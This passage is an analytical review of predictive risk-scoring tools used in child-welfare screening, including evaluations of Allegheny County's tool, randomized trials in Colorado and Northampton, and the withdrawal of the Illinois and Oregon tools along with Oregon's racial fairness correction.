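A California project comes closest to a direct comparison with SDM. Researchers including Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built a model like Allegheny's and compared the 7 percent of children it placed at highest risk with an equal-sized group that SDM rated very high risk. Of the model's group, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of SDM's. The model's group also had more substantiated allegations of abuse, 33.0 versus 12.8 percent, which is a fairer test because the SDM form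 aims to predict new maltreatment rather than placement. The researchers had an interest in the result, but one would expect a model that uses a family's whole record to do better than a one-page form.

### The comparison with hospital injuries

A model could predict removals well simply by learning which families the authorities treat harshly. To test for this, the developers linked the county's reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. Hospital staff don't see the score, and a child's broken arm doesn't depend on a caseworker's opinion of the parents. Vaithianathan and colleagues published a separate paper on hospital injuries in 2020. Their 2019 methodology report gives these odds ratios for later hospital visits, comparing children in high-risk reports with other children:

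| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The injury results are good evidence that the score reflects more than the habits of caseworkers and judges. But the relationship between the score and later injury is modest, and it is weaker for Black children.

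Vaithianathan and colleagues used cancer as a check because maltreatment does not cause it, so a valid score should be unrelated to it. They conclude that there was no strong relationship, and that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only." Their figures do not support so firm a conclusion. Among children who were not Black, cancer had a slightly higher odds ratio than injury from abuse, and its confidence interval, 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. One possible reason is that families with more contact with public services have both higher scores and more complete hospital records. If so, this could also explain some of the relationship between scores and injuries.

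The developers also looked at deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a report. The rate rose by an average of 0.074 per 1,000 children with each additional point on the score, so it would be only about 1.4 per 1,000 higher for children scoring 20 than for children scoring 1. The score is related to these outcomes, but much too weakly to identify which children will die.

### Changes in screening after 2016

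Stanford University won the county's competition for a contract to conduct an outside evaluation, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In their first report, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children in GPS reports from the 19 months before the tool with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018.

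The evaluators counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action or received another report within two months. This accuracy rose when the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children than for white children. Decisions to screen reports out may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six, possibly because the county had just stopped requiring a home visit before screening out reports about children that age. The share of reports that screeners sent for investigation had been falling, and the decline stopped. Outcomes did not become more consistent across the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare.

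The definition of accuracy is weak because a second call from an angry relative would make the first investigation count as correct. Investigators' decisions to take further action are a better measure, particularly since the investigators could not see the score.

The same researchers later evaluated the revised tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the same period before the tool with reports from October 2019 to October 2020. These are the shares of children in GPS reports that the county screened in, after adjustment for differences between the two periods:

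| Risk category | Before the tool | With the revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Low | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| High-risk protocol | 55.8% | 77.2% |
| All | 46.6% | 48.3% |

Most of the change is in the last category before the total, where the computer selects an investigation by default. There was little change for reports with a high score but no default, so the default seems to have mattered much more than the score itself.

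It is harder to tell whether children benefited. The share of children removed within 180 days of an investigated GPS report fell by about a third, from 8.0 to 5.3 percent. But removals fell by the same proportion, from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, after the abuse reports that the county must investigate, for which the score is not used. Something other than the tool therefore probably explains most of the decline.

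New reports within 180 days became slightly less common, by 1.2 percentage points after an investigation and 1.4 points after a screen-out. This result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments, since the unadjusted share of investigated children with a new report rose from 23 to 30 percent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that children whose reports the county screened out became less likely to have a later report that led to an investigation and services. They treat this as a sign of better decisions, but a family that gets a low score once will often get a low score again, so the tool itself could have caused the second report to be screened out.

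The researchers conclude that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements. They caution that three years separated the two periods and that the pandemic began during the second. No study of Allegheny has compared reports randomly assigned to be screened with or without the score, as a later trial in Colorado did.

### How screeners used the score

The county intended the score to help most when a caller gave limited information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied whether screeners relied on it selectively in this way. After the county introduced the tool, screeners' decisions matched the risk of removal more closely. During the tool's first year, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score, which created a natural test of whether screeners would follow incorrect scores.

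Screeners generally did not follow the incorrect scores. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screen-in rates followed the scores that the reports should have had more closely than the scores screeners saw. Screeners had heard the allegation and could open the same records that the tool used, so a family with a long history would look worrying even if its displayed score was low.

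The county takes this as evidence that its staff use the score without relying on it too much. That seems reasonable, though it was a mild test because the fault affected few reports and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Screeners who ignored the score altogether would also have produced this pattern, but the change in their decisions after 2016 suggests that they paid it some attention.

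Chouldechova and colleagues had asked screeners to rate each case from 1 to 3 for both risk and the severity of any threat to the child's safety. The screeners' decisions matched the product of these two ratings better than they matched the tool's score. Supervisors also overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. Under the revised tool, the county screened out about 18 percent of the children in the high-risk category. Of these, 2.8 percent entered foster care within 180 days, compared with 9.3 percent of the high-risk children whose reports it investigated. Supervisors' good choices may explain this difference, but an investigation also makes a removal more likely.

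In a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different information to see what would change, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* calls their efforts to understand the tool a collaborative "game." Some also felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. The county has since said it will train new staff in how the tool works and give them feedback on their overrides.

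### Two answers about racial disparity

About 13 percent of the county's residents are Black, but over half of its reports involve a Black child. Two studies of the tool's effect on this disparity seem to contradict each other.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The score alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. In the screeners' decisions the gap was 9 points, which suggests that they were correcting the algorithm.

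Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, which suggests that the tool partly offset a racial disparity in workers' decisions.

| Who decides | Gap in screen-in rates | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
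| Screeners with the tool | About 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| The score alone | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

The samples differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Both studies can be right because they address different questions. Cheng's team estimated what would happen if the score replaced the county's screeners, while Rittenhouse's team studied what happened when the county added the tool. A county deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs Rittenhouse's findings. Cheng's findings are relevant to letting the score decide automatically, and they are a strong argument against it.

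The racial gap in screen-in rates shrank most among high-scoring reports. In the second Stanford evaluation, the adjusted screen-in rate for the high-risk category rose from 51.6 to 78.3 percent for white children and from 58.7 to 77.6 percent for Black children. The difference disappeared because investigations increased more for white families than for Black families. Both groups benefited if investigations protect children, but parents who experience investigations as a threat may view the change less favorably.

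The overall results after 2019 are less encouraging. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's unadjusted figures, the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates grew from 6.7 points before the tool to 13.5 points with the revised version, when the county screened in 56.6 percent of Black children and 43.2 percent of white children. With adjustment, the gap shrank from 5.0 to 3.4 points, a change that could be due to chance. Rittenhouse's data end before October 2019, but their yearly estimates also show the overall gap falling when the tool was introduced and later rebounding, with only the improvement among high-risk reports lasting.

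Part of the growth may be unrelated to the tool. In July 2019 the county began fully investigating most new reports about families with open cases, which it had usually screened out before. Rittenhouse's team excluded these families and the Stanford team did not. But the Stanford adjustment also compares children in the same risk category, so it can show that workers treat Black and white children with similar scores more alike while hiding any disparity that arises because Black children have higher scores.

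Whether those higher scores are fair depends on the outcome the model predicts. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that, if anything, white and other non-Black children had scores slightly too high for their actual rate of removal. But removal itself may be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model that accurately predicts biased removals will reproduce the bias, and comparing its scores with removal rates will not reveal it.

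Rittenhouse's team also found that the gap in removals within three months fell by about half. When they used the abuse reports that must be investigated as a control group, the estimate was similar, at 1.7 percentage points, but statistically weaker. In its 2024 review, the county quotes larger effects from a 2023 draft, including an 83 percent reduction in the screening gap for high-risk reports, compared with 65 percent in the April 2024 version. The researchers disclose that two of them built the tool, and say that the county did not commission the study.

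### Objections and the county's replies

Gerchick and colleagues argued in 2023 that the developers' technical choices were policy choices made without democratic oversight. One was to show only the highest score in a household, which can make a whole family "risky by association." This has a large effect, since scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children but the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of reports. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such score. Siblings' scores are related, so the true figure is lower, but larger families still have more chances to trigger the protocol.

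They also objected to the use of facts that a family can never change. Version 2 counted whether certain people in a report had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago. Like SDM's points for old reports, this may improve prediction, but a parent who has since changed can't stop that history from counting.

The county generally answers ethical objections by saying that it consulted the community, published the design and commissioned an independent ethical review. The reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, found the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives. Accuracy is a reasonable defense of using some model, but it does not settle whether to use the highest score or keep permanent marks, since the county could change either and still have a model.

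In discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 parents and professionals, participants raised broader concerns. They feared more surveillance, and many would have preferred to give the money to families. The county considers most of these concerns unjustified and points out that the participants had not seen evidence that the tool reduced racial gaps. But that evidence would not have addressed the concern about surveillance, because the tool requires the county to link records from many services.

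The dispute drew national attention in April 2022, when the Associated Press reported on Cheng's findings. The county replied that the findings described a hypothetical system, since the score had never made decisions alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues make the same point. It is correct, but the high-risk protocol determines the initial decision on about a quarter of reports, and supervisors usually do not override it. Oregon dropped a related model that year, while Allegheny kept its own.

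In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the Justice Department's civil rights division was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Version 1 had used detailed records of mental health and drug treatment, so parents who sought help could have raised their own scores. In its defense, the county said that such records help predict removal and that it had dropped some of them over time. Version 2 dropped most of them because the diagnostic categories had changed and no longer matched the old data. It still used data on whether people had received these services and how recently, and the developers planned to restore more detail. The scrutiny does not appear to have led to a public finding against the county.

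## A randomized trial of a screening algorithm in Colorado

The main Allegheny evaluations compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills instead randomized which families got a score from a closely related tool. They report the trial in *Better Together*, last revised in February 2026. They did not build the tool they tested, but the trial was part of a research program led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, two of the Allegheny tool's developers.

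The paper describes the site only as one of Colorado's largest counties, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County. WHYY's April 2022 news story *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* also describes Larimer as testing a tool modeled on Allegheny's.

### The morning meeting

For most reports in Larimer County, a team decides whether to investigate. Three or four teams meet every weekday morning. Each has about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. Jefferson County, also in Colorado, calls its version a RED team, for "Review, Evaluate and Direct," according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *In Colorado, Making Smarter Decisions About Child Welfare Investigations*.

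Suppose the teacher's call about the six-year-old boy and his baby sister reaches one of these teams. Someone reads out the allegation, one member looks up the family's records, and another types notes in a shared document. A member, usually the supervisor, enters the report's number in the tool. If a score is available, the screen shows one from 1 to 20 for each child and displays the highest most prominently. A chart shows the likelihood of removal within two years at each score. It is under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The team then talks until everyone agrees.

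The score gives the team almost no new facts, because workers could already look up nearly everything the model uses. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the family's past contact with CPS. The model does not use the current allegation, so the two children would get the same scores if the teacher had called only to say that the boy seemed tired. The team has to weigh the score against what the caller said. Unlike in Allegheny, no score set a default decision, and teams did not have to look at the scores. Their notes record a score for 73 percent of the children who had one available.

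### Assigning families by chance

The trial ran from November 1, 2020, to March 29, 2022. When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned its scores to be shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Keeping the same assignment was important because 42 percent of the children had another report during the trial. The final sample has 4,681 children from 2,832 reports, with 2,583 children in the group whose scores were shown and 2,098 in the group whose scores were hidden.

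A coding error in the random assignment overwrote the status of some families, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. The attempted correction then assigned children with no mother on record individually, and if siblings had different statuses, the whole group got the tool. Three such siblings had only a 1 in 8 chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2) of having no score. The analysis adjusts for this, and the two groups were similar in earlier hospital visits and other characteristics. The sample also omits emergencies that the hotline sent straight to an investigator, because the system calculated scores overnight.

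### Hospital visits

Grimon and Mills obtained hospital and emergency room records for the whole state through June 2022. They counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after a child's first report so that medical checks prompted by CPS would not distort the results. These are the numbers of visits per 1,000 children, with 95 percent margins of error calculated from the published standard errors:

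| Type of visit | Without the tool | Change with the tool | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −69 | −153 to +15 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | −71 to +3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as some for asthma | 137 | −16 | −49 to +17 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −34 | −69 to +1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | −12 to +2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | −9 to +5 |

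The second row shows the paper's best-known result, a 21 percent drop in injury visits, with a margin of error from a 43 percent drop to a 2 percent rise. The margins in the other rows also include zero, so the statistical case depends on an index that combines all six measures. The index fell by 0.050 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.001 to 0.099. The six estimates all point in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they are not independent, because one visit can count in several rows.

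The index gives each type of visit equal weight, however rare, so one visit for confirmed maltreatment moves it roughly ten times as much as one high-priority visit. A simple count of distinct visits fell by 13 percent, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

A few children with very bad outcomes also strongly affect the results. Without the tool, 1.5 percent of children (about 31) were in the worst 1 percent on the index, compared with 0.6 percent (about 16) with it. Grimon and Mills base a cost estimate on this difference, assuming that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment. That would save the public $1.25 million, while the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and an extreme hospital record does not prove maltreatment, so the savings are speculative.

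The researchers listed injuries and emergency visits as outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for trials, before the trial began. They added a more detailed list in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital data, so they could not have picked outcomes because the results looked good. They did not specify in advance the index that combined the visits, but other ways of combining them gave similar results. The original plan also included a version of the tool that explained its scores. The county's side dropped it as impractical, so the trial did not test whether explanations would help.

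Hospital records do not depend on caseworkers' decisions, but they are an imperfect measure of harm. Many injuries are accidents, and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. Parents who fear CPS might also avoid hospitals, which would look like a drop in harm. However, the total number of visits hardly changed, which is some evidence that parents did not avoid hospitals.

CPS's own records show no clear benefit from the tool. The share of children with a new report was 61.2 percent without the tool and 1.8 percentage points lower with it, plus or minus about 4 points. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

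### How outcomes could improve without following the score

The tool did not lead to more investigations. Teams screened in about 30 percent of children with or without it, and they did not shift toward children with high scores. An earlier draft of the paper reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and have since excluded those children.

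Their explanation is that an investigation does not always help the highest-risk children most. A child who scores 20 may gain little from another visit if CPS investigated the family three months ago, while a child who scores 8 may gain a lot if a violent partner has just moved in. Among children with the highest score, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the previous year. By summarizing a family's history, the score may have left the team more time to discuss what had changed.

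The main evidence that the tool improved teams' choices comes from the children whose reports they screened out. Random assignment had made the two groups equally prone to harm at the start, so if screened-out children later do better in one group, its teams were probably better at choosing the more endangered children to investigate. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.060 lower in the group with the tool, though the margin of error (−0.125 to +0.005) just includes zero.

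Choosing better which children to investigate reduces harm only if investigations protect children, and these estimates imply a lot of protection. If the 70 percent of children whom teams screened out faced 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those screened out without the tool, the other 30 percent must have faced 0.06 × 70/30, or 0.14, more. Yet the investigated children ended up with about 0.03 less harm than those investigated without the tool, so each investigation would have had to prevent about 0.17 more than one made without it. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than other children. Only 3 percent of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days, so most of the protection would have had to come from visits and services. That is possible, but the true benefit is probably smaller than the main estimate.

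Investigators' findings offer some support. Investigators recorded an injury for 6 percent of the children they investigated without the tool and 11 percent with it, a difference of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Only a fifth of these injuries were in categories such as bruises, burns and fractures.

Grimon and Mills also analyzed the teams' notes. With the tool, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time, such as "new" or "prior," rose from 65 to 69 percent. These changes fit their explanation but are small. Words like "kids" may have become more common just because the tool listed a score for each child. In the registry, they had said they were particularly interested in words about the severity of the current allegation, which neither category measures.

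The improvement was concentrated in difficult cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to a hospital. A quick summary should help most in such cases. But these children also had more hospital visits to begin with, so there was more room for improvement.

Grimon and Mills conclude that a default like Allegheny's would add little once teams can see the score. Screened-out children who scored 20 had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 more when teams had it. Chance could explain that difference. They also simulated investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored this rule, it did not clearly outperform teams using the tool, and more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated.

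### Results for Black children

Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the racial results are imprecise. Without the tool, teams' screen-in rate was 19 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children with similar scores, with a margin of error from 4 to 34 points. The tool reduced the racial gap by an estimated 13 points, but the margin of error runs from a 34-point reduction to an 8-point increase.

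The clearest change was among children with below-median scores. In the regression, their gap was 43 points without the tool (60 according to the paper's text) and about 2 points with it. Some groups in this comparison have as few as 23 children. In the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered, which uses the full range of scores, the change is smaller and could be due to chance.

Among reports scoring above the median, the tool made almost no difference to the gap. In Allegheny, by contrast, the lasting improvement was among high-scoring reports, where the default led to more investigations of white families. If both results hold, Larimer's teams narrowed the gap differently, by investigating fewer low-scoring Black children.

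The tool may also have reduced differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but chance could explain each change. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result because of a mistake in using the statistical software. Allegheny's 2024 review still quotes the 2022 draft's estimates of a 50 percent reduction in the racial screening gap and a 56 percent reduction in the gap in injury hospitalizations. Neither estimate should count as an established effect.

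### Learning, and agencies with a single screener

The same workers discussed families with and without scores. If they learned from the scores which histories should worry them, they could have applied that knowledge to unscored families too. This would have improved those families' outcomes and caused the trial to understate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills infer that workers learned little, because the estimated effect was similar across the first three quarters of the children to enter the trial. But workers could have learned most of it in the first few weeks. The effect disappeared in the last quarter, possibly because the hospital records ended only months later.

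The tool could also have harmed the comparison group if teams gave less attention to families without a score, which would exaggerate the benefit. Grimon and Mills compared days with many scored families to days with few and found no sign of this, but their margins of error are wide. Assigning whole offices to use the tool or not would avoid both problems but require many more offices.

The result also may not carry over to an agency where one screener handles each call. Larimer's teams spent an average of about 20 minutes on a decision, and everyone had to agree. If one member gave too much weight to a score of 19, another could point out that nothing in the call suggested abuse. A screener working alone has no such check. The benefit did not clearly depend on team size, but most teams had four to six members, so this is weak evidence about a screener working alone. Larimer is also 92 percent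 white and investigates a smaller share of reports than the country as a whole.

### Two other randomized trials

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced its tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. This is probably the trial that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analyzed, which Grimon and Mills describe as a trial of a similar tool at a different agency. The trial randomly assigned the tool to a team for a day rather than to a household, so a family without a score could get one the next time someone reported it. The tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5 percent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and investigation rates changed somewhat. The trial could not show whether children were safer, because of how it assigned the tool and because the pandemic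 disrupted it.

The newest trial was about the same size as Larimer's but had a different result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Little changed for lower-risk children. New maltreatment reports fell, and the study found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

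Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, while Larimer's teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Both trials reported benefits, but they support different advice about how closely staff should follow a score. Northampton's drop in new reports is also harder to interpret than Larimer's hospital results, because the additional foster care placements could have caused part of the drop.

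## Predictive tools withdrawn in Illinois and Oregon, and federal policy since

Illinois stopped using its statewide predictive tool in 2017, and Oregon dropped its own in 2022. The director of the Illinois agency thought its tool predicted very little. Oregon's tool ranked children fairly well, but officials worried about racial disparities and were changing how the hotline worked.

### Rapid Safety Feedback

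The Illinois tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, came from Hillsborough County, Florida, where the nonprofit Eckerd Kids, later called Eckerd Connects, managed child welfare services. After a series of child deaths, Eckerd reviewed nine of them and all 1,500 of the county's open cases, according to Lindert (2016), who testified to Congress for Eckerd. It concluded that better safety plans, supervisors' reviews and home visits could prevent some deaths and serious injuries. A for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied a model that picked out the new cases most like those in which children had died. The warning signs included a child under three, a parent's partner in the home, domestic violence and substance abuse, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an overview by the technology company CAI. Specialists then reviewed the flagged cases and coached the caseworkers.

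The score was therefore used to choose cases for a second look, not to decide whether to investigate. A national commission on child abuse deaths called the approach innovative, and Eckerd Kids was soon adapting it for Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine and Oklahoma.

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) hired Eckerd without competitive bidding, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. The program gave each child reported to the hotline a score from 1 to 100. State staff saw this score as the probability that the child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. The program gave about 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or more, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

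If those percentages had been right, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered serious injury. That is hard to believe for one state, since the whole country has fewer than 2,000 such deaths a year, although serious injuries are more common. Eckerd later said it regretted wording that suggested it could predict the probability of harm, according to WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017). The score was supposed to show how closely a child's case resembled past cases of death or severe maltreatment.

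A child can closely fit the profile of children who were seriously harmed and still be unlikely to be harmed. Suppose that 100 of 150,000 children later die or suffer serious injury, and that the profile fits 60 of them and 4,040 others. A child who fits the profile then has a 60 in 4,100 chance of death or serious injury, or about 1.5 percent. That is 22 times the average risk and a good reason for a second look. But a caseworker who reads "90 percent" must either treat thousands of children as if they were about to die or be seriously injured, or stop believing the number.

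The program also failed to predict the deaths of children whom the agency had investigated several times, including Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, according to The Chronicle of Social Change. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much," the Associated Press (2017) reported.

A few missed deaths are weak evidence about accuracy, since the useful tool in the example above would also miss 40 of the 100 children. A better test would compare the share of deaths the program flagged with the share of all cases it flagged. If it flagged 3 percent of all cases, flagging 3 percent of the deaths would make it no better than picking cases at random, while flagging 30 percent would make it worth keeping for choosing which cases to review.

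Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* defended the predictive tool, saying its 4,100 alerts were under 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases the tool had analyzed in two years. That works out to about 40 alerts a week. Eckerd also said the scores were meant for quality reviewers rather than frontline caseworkers. Route Fifty, however, describes caseworkers overwhelmed by alerts. Both accounts can be right if Illinois passed the scores to caseworkers without hiring enough reviewers.

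Errors in the records were another problem. Eckerd said that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, while Route Fifty blames both organizations. After ending the program, the department set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered seeking a change in the law to let it keep records of unproven allegations. A model can't use a family's history if the agency has deleted it or filed it under another case, which may explain some of the deaths the model failed to predict.

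Very high risk scores did not always change how the department handled a family. Its contracts required private agencies to accept the families it referred for services at home, including some rated as having a 99 percent probability of a child's death or serious injury. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) argues that, whether or not the ratings were statistically sound, they should have made staff ask whether the child needed more services or a court case. This criticism is fair, because staff who believed a rating could not defend treating the case as routine, and the department had no reason to keep paying for ratings its staff did not believe.

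Outsiders had little chance to discover the problem. In December 2016, a year before the program ended, someone used the public-records website MuckRock to ask the department for any studies of the program's accuracy and for its recent inputs and outputs (*Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback*). A public table of what happened to children at each score would have shown whether "90 percent" was accurate.

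CAI also describes a 2022 study in the journal *Child Abuse and Neglect* that found no statistically significant reduction in later severe maltreatment among children flagged by Rapid Safety Feedback. Severe maltreatment is rare, so a study could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result gives other states little reason to adopt the program.

### Oregon's two predictions

A November 2019 report by Oregon's Department of Human Services describes how the agency built its Safety at Screening Tool and what problem it hoped to solve. In 2012, the state's screeners sent 43 percent of 67,466 reports for investigation. By 2018, they were sending 51 percent of 85,974, which raised the number of investigations from about 29,000 to about 44,000. Yet 8 percent of the reports they screened out led to a child's removal within two years, compared with 13 percent of those they sent for investigation.

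The department based its tool on Allegheny's but used only child welfare records, with no data from jails, birth certificates or public benefits. The tool looked back only 18 months because the state's database began in 2011 and the developers wanted an equal amount of history for every report. The limit also meant that a parent's old reports eventually stopped counting, whereas critics of Allegheny's tool objected that some information counted against parents permanently.

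If the teacher in the earlier example had called Oregon's hotline about the six-year-old boy and his baby sister, the screener would have typed in the details and, about nine seconds later, seen two scores for each child:

- the likelihood of removal within two years if CPS investigated the report
- the likelihood of a later report that CPS would investigate if it screened this one out

The developers trained a separate model for each outcome, one on investigated reports and the other on screened-out reports, because an investigation can change what happens to a child. Allegheny had stopped predicting new reports a year earlier, partly because of repeated calls in custody disputes. Oregon's version was less affected by such calls because it counted only new reports that screeners accepted.

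Scores ran from 1 to 4, and the screener also saw the highest score in the report. The developers avoided a finer scale because screeners might unknowingly require a higher score to investigate some kinds of families than others. Screeners saw the scores only after entering the details, so that a high score would not affect how they gathered information.

To estimate the possible gains, the department calculated the scores that 144,166 children in old reports would have received. These are the results for the removal score:

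| Score | Share of children | Investigated | Removed within two years | Removed within two years, if screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 21% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 61% | 47% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 1% | 0.4% |

Screeners had left a third of the highest-scoring children without an investigation, and 40 percent of those children later entered care. They had also investigated 7,353 children with a score of 1, about 11 percent of all children investigated. Only about 1 percent of these 7,353 had to leave home.

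The table shows that the tool could rank children, but the gains are hypothetical. Screeners might have ignored the scores, and some low-scoring children may have stayed safely at home because an investigation brought their families help.

### Equalizing the errors

The developers thought that leaving race out of the model would not remove bias, because other facts, such as the number of earlier reports, can stand in for race. They included the child's race among more than 180 variables and then corrected the results.

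They wanted each racial group to have similar rates of two kinds of error. A false alarm is a score of 3 or 4 for a child who stays at home, and a miss is a score of 1 or 2 for a child whom CPS later removes. The report labels the groups only with abbreviations, which most likely stand for the names in this table:

| Group | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
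|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White or Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The false-alarm percentages are shares of the children who stayed at home, and the miss percentages of those who did not. Before the correction, Native American children who stayed at home were about twice as likely as others to get a high score. Black children had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than white or Asian children, although the debate about Allegheny might suggest otherwise.

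The correction gave each group its own cutoffs. In an invented example, CPS will remove 100 of the 1,000 children in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The tool at first flags every child whose predicted risk is at least 20 percent, and its error rates match Oregon's for Black and Native American children. The developers then lower the cutoff to 17 percent for group A and raise it to 24 percent for group B.

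| | Group A, same cutoff | Group B, same cutoff | Group A, own cutoff | Group B, own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and later removed | 64 of 100 | 152 of 200 | 71 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Flagged but not removed | 135 of 900 | 272 of 800 | 189 of 900 | 216 of 800 |
| Miss rate | 36% | 24% | 29% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 34% | 21% | 27% |
| Share of flagged children later removed | 32% | 36% | 27% | 39% |

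The error rates are now much closer, but the figures in the last row are further apart. Flagged children now have a 27 percent chance of removal in group A and a 39 percent chance in group B. A child with a predicted risk of 22 percent is flagged in group A but not in group B.

Whether this is fair depends on why group B has more removals. If CPS removes group B's children too readily, the model overstates their danger, and a higher cutoff partly corrects for that. If those children are in more danger, the higher cutoff leaves more endangered children unflagged. The error rates can't distinguish between these cases, because they are calculated as if every removal were necessary.

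The correction lowered the removal model's accuracy from 81 to 79 percent, which Oregon DHS considered a small loss. But a tool that flagged nobody would have been 93 percent accurate, so the rates of false alarms and missed removals are more informative. Across the 144,166 children, the correction would have added roughly 5,000 false alarms and caught roughly 400 more children whom CPS later removed. Most of the added false alarms would have involved children who were not Native American.

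Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) asks whether pressure to avoid reinforcing racial disparities will make such tools less effective. In Oregon, correcting for these disparities barely weakened the ranking. With the correction, 55 percent of the highest-scoring children entered care, compared with 56 percent without it, so the choice was mainly about which families would bear the errors.

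### The return to a checklist

Oregon stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022. The department told its staff that the change would reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman said the algorithm could not be combined with the new screening process, but would not elaborate on the disparities.

Equal error rates do not produce equal rates of investigation. In the example, the corrected tool still flags 26 percent of group A and 36 percent of group B. Officials who cared mainly about how many families of each race CPS investigated could reasonably have found the fairness correction inadequate and dropped the tool for reasons of equity, even though it was built around that correction.

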